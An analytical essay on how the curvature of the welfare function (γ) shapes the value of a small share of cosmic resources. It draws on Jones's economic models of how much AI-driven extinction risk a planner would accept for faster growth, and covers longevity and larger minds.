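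Small differences in γ matter a great deal at cosmic sizes. The table uses 10³⁴ times present affluence for the whole endowment, 10³⁰ times for the share, and death as the zero point.

| γ | Ceiling | Neutral consumption per year | Welfare with 0.01% | Welfare with everything | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | $4 | 9,996 | 25,115 | 40% |
| 0.99 | none | $82 | 105.5 | 124.8 | 85% |
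| 1 | none | $99 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 89% |
| 1.01 | 106 | $118 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 93% |
| 1.1 | 16 | $364 | 15.99 | 16.00 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 7 | $5,700 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 100% |

Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" is slightly too high for a logarithm, but correct if γ is 1.01. No survey could detect that difference, because a γ of 1.01 would reduce the effect of each log unit by only 7% across a thousandfold range of incomes. Oparina and colleagues found slopes of 0.37 within poor countries, 0.52 within lower-middle-income countries, 0.53 within upper-middle-income countries and 0.45 within rich countries. These vary by much more than 7%, and in no consistent direction.

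The income data are therefore good evidence that γ is near 1, but we can't use them to determine whether policy C keeps 40% of the value of everything or nearly all of it.

### What the ceiling costs

With γ = 2, giving up 99.99% of the reachable stars has essentially no effect on people's welfare. Gaining the stars doesn't add much either, because moving from present affluence to policy C raises welfare by only a sixth, from 6 to 7.

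A ceiling on welfare also doesn't make a share more valuable if it leaves people poor. In the economy a thousand times richer than today's, 0.01% comes to $4,000 a year per person. Under the logarithm, this share is worth 29% as much as the whole. Under the curve with γ = 2, it is worth −43% as much, because $4,000 is below that curve's neutral consumption of $5,700.

MacAskill suspects that the best feasible futures may improve on today's world far more than a common-sense utopia would. On the γ = 2 curve, a year of present affluence already has 86% of the highest possible welfare, and $57,000 a year is enough for 90%. This is hard to believe of any life that ends after eighty years and usually includes illness and grief. The ceiling of 7 follows from assuming that the curve keeps bending at the same rate above $40,000 as below it, not from evidence about the best possible life.

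The formula gives worse results at low incomes, where it implies that life is bad for a large part of humanity. A year on $500 has a welfare of −73, so one very poor person's year would cancel out twelve affluent ones. If incomes in the sample of Oparina and colleagues follow a bell curve on a log scale, about 60% of their respondents live on less than $5,700 a year. The sample doesn't represent each country in proportion to its population, and income isn't quite the same as consumption, but the conclusion would hold after large corrections.

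Cordoba and Ripoll (2012) point out in *Life, death and world inequality* that life expectancy has risen considerably around the world since 1970, while consumption per head has fallen or stagnated in some countries. With γ = 2, a measure of progress would count longer lives as a loss in a country where most people consume less than $5,700, though almost nobody who lives there would agree.

These objections count against using γ = 2 for everyone, rich and poor, but they don't rule out a ceiling on welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that welfare is logarithmic up to $500,000 a year and follows the γ = 2 pattern above that. Neutral consumption stays at $99, and the curve is logarithmic throughout the range that Killingsworth considers well covered. Welfare is 8.5 at $500,000 and can never exceed 9.5. Policy C then keeps practically all the value of the whole endowment and is more than 1.5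 times as good as present affluence.

### Evidence from the value of life

The risks that people accept can also tell us about γ. Richer people pay more to avoid a given risk of death, partly because their lives contain more welfare and partly because they miss each dollar less. If income rises by 1%, the formula implies that the value of a life-year rises by about

γ + 1/6 percent

at present affluence. Doubling a person's income would therefore multiply the value of a life-year by 2.2 with a logarithm and by 4.3 with γ = 2.

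Economists observed a much smaller increase. Kaplow's *Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* cites estimates from jobs and consumer products in which a 1% rise in income increases the value of life by 0.5% to 0.6%. Doubling income would then raise it by only 41% to 52%. Matching this would require a γ of about 0.4, at which a 0.01% share would be worth only about 0.4% as much as the whole.

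Kaplow contrasts this with studies of financial choices, which usually put γ above 1 and often far above it. The two kinds of choice imply opposite conclusions about policy C, and estimates from wellbeing surveys fall in between. This may mean that no single γ describes people, or that choices about small risks reveal little about how good people's lives are. The low figure is also problematic because γ = 0.4 implies that a person with no consumption would have a life worth living.

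### Jones's gamble with extinction

Jones's reason for comparing these curves was to find out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow by a rate g, but also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Death has a welfare of 0, so the planner maximizes

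e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT).

One more year of use risks losing everything that life is worth, at a probability of δ. In return, consumption grows by g. The two balance when

value of a life-year / c = g/δ.

Jones assumes 10% growth a year and, in the main case, a 1% annual risk, so g/δ is 10. He says the risk figures are made up. A life-year today is worth only six times a year's consumption. On these assumptions, it makes sense to start, and to continue until people are rich enough that a life-year is worth ten times a year's consumption.

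With a logarithm, the ratio is ū + ln c, where ū is the welfare of a year at present affluence. The planner stops when

c = exp(g/δ − ū).

If ū is 6, c is e⁴, or about 55. Society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Jones compares this rise to the gap in living standards between the United States and the least developed countries. With γ = 2, the ratio reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%, so society stops the AI after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction.

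| Curve | Neutral consumption per year | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, ū = 5 | $270 | 148-fold | 50 | 39% |
| Logarithm, ū = 6 | $99 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| Logarithm, ū = 7 | $36 | 20-fold | 30 | 26% |
| γ = 2, present affluence worth 6 | $5,700 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3, present affluence worth 6 | $11,100 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

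The logarithmic rows differ only in the level of consumption at which welfare is zero. Raising this neutral level from $36 to $270 a year, both far below what any American lives on, adds 13 percentage points to the acceptable risk of human extinction. Leaving out the constant sets ū to 0, which treats life at today's consumption as no better than death. The planner would then run the AI for a century and accept a 63% risk of extinction.

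The annual risk matters even more. If it is 2%, g/δ is only 5, already below 6, so the planner never starts under any curve in Jones's table. This result is for an average American, though, and Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. With a logarithm and ū = 6, a planner for people on $5,000 a year would run the same AI for almost 11 years, until they had about $14,700 a year, at a total extinction risk of 19%.

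In a second model, Jones compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year and calculates what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking. He also considers a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the possibility that AI halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
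|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1.01, welfare has a ceiling, but it is so high that infinite consumption would justify a 93% risk of killing everyone. When γ is 1, the ceiling disappears and any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable. Jones writes that this "strikes me as unappealing" and adds that much of economics focuses on γ above 1.

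He also chose γ = 2 for his later work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from a value of $10 million per life. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending 5% of output every year, if the spending removed the risk.

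Jones then allowed for uncertainty about the size of the risk and how far spending can reduce it. Over 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged about 8% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, usually because the risk was small or money could do little to reduce it. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations. The initial $100,000 depends only on what people pay for safety at today's incomes, so it doesn't require a theory of what vast wealth is worth.

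### A 92% chance of extinction

The logarithm leads to a more extreme gamble when the prize is policy C. A year at present affluence is worth 6, and a year with the 0.01% share is worth 75.1. Suppose humanity can keep what it has or take a gamble in which everyone either gets that share or dies. With equal lifespans and death at zero, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − risk of death) × 75.1 = 6,

which gives a risk of 92%. A planner with logarithmic welfare should accept anything lower. With γ = 2, the limit is 14%, and on the illustrative curve that stays logarithmic up to $500,000, it is 37%.

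The 92% is hard to defend. People don't seem to reject the gamble only because they are attached to the life they have. Suppose everyone already owned ten million stars and had to choose between falling to $40,000 a year for certain and a gamble with an 8% chance of keeping the stars and a 92% chance of death. The logarithm implies that these options are equally good too, but surely most people would take the $40,000.

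Putting a separate value on humanity's survival lowers the acceptable risk, but to bring it down to 10%, extinction would have to be 616 log units a year worse than everyone's death, or about a hundred present-day years of life for every year that passes. Someone who holds that view is hardly relying on the logarithm any more. The gamble shows that either welfare stops being logarithmic well before people own ten million stars, or we shouldn't judge such risks by expected welfare. In the first case, policy C is probably more than 89% as good as policy A. In the second, the retained fraction can no longer be interpreted as a gamble.

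Moorhouse and MacAskill object that views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit are fanatical, because they justify such gambles. For the welfare of a fixed human population, known physics limits this fanaticism. To justify trading present affluence for a 1% chance of riches and a 99% chance of death, the riches would have to be about 10²⁵⁸ times what people have now. Even computing at the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach would provide far less than that, and a logarithmic planner would need at least about a 4% chance of success to gamble on it. Such a planner would therefore not stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance, but accepting a 96% risk of extinction for a large enough prize is little more reassuring.

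### Longer lives and larger minds

All these curves describe how much welfare one year of one ordinary human life can contain. A defender of large shares can accept that this amount has a limit and still want more stars, if stars can provide something besides more welfare per year of such a life.

Longer life is the obvious candidate. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, halving death rates raises the acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%, while replacing that growth with infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person can die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe, and cares about the total chance of dying. In his simple example, a fixed number of people are born each year and live equally well. Doubling their lifespan doubles total welfare, so a planner who values all generations equally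 would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

A ceiling on yearly welfare doesn't limit a lifetime's welfare if people can stretch their resources over more years. With γ = 2, a person who owns a fixed stock and can live until it runs out gets the most lifetime welfare by consuming twice the neutral amount, about $11,400 a year. Ten thousand times the stock then pays for ten thousand times as many equally good years. The 0.01% share would therefore be worth 0.01% of the whole, whether γ is 2 or yearly welfare is logarithmic (γ = 1).

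Resources might also buy larger minds, or faster ones that experience more in the same time. Suppose a person could expand their mind to m times its present size, and that this multiplied both their capacity for welfare and the resources they needed. With R for their resources, a year would be worth

m × ln(R / (m × x₀)).

The best size and the year's welfare at that size both equal R/(e × x₀), so welfare grows in direct proportion to resources. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries escape diminishing returns in this way, and so would a human who could become one.

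The expansion needn't be that efficient to matter. If a mind's capacity for welfare grew only with the tenth root of its size, a mind a thousand times larger would have about twice the capacity. Total welfare would then grow with the tenth root of resources, and the 0.01% share would be worth 40% as much as the whole, the same as in the table for γ = 0.9.

Surveys provide no evidence on this, because no income today buys a second century of life or a mind twice the size. People also might not want such changes, and someone whose mind had grown a billion times larger might no longer be the person who agreed to the change. A person who wants to remain roughly human gets little from the extra stars once they have enough resources to live as long as they want.
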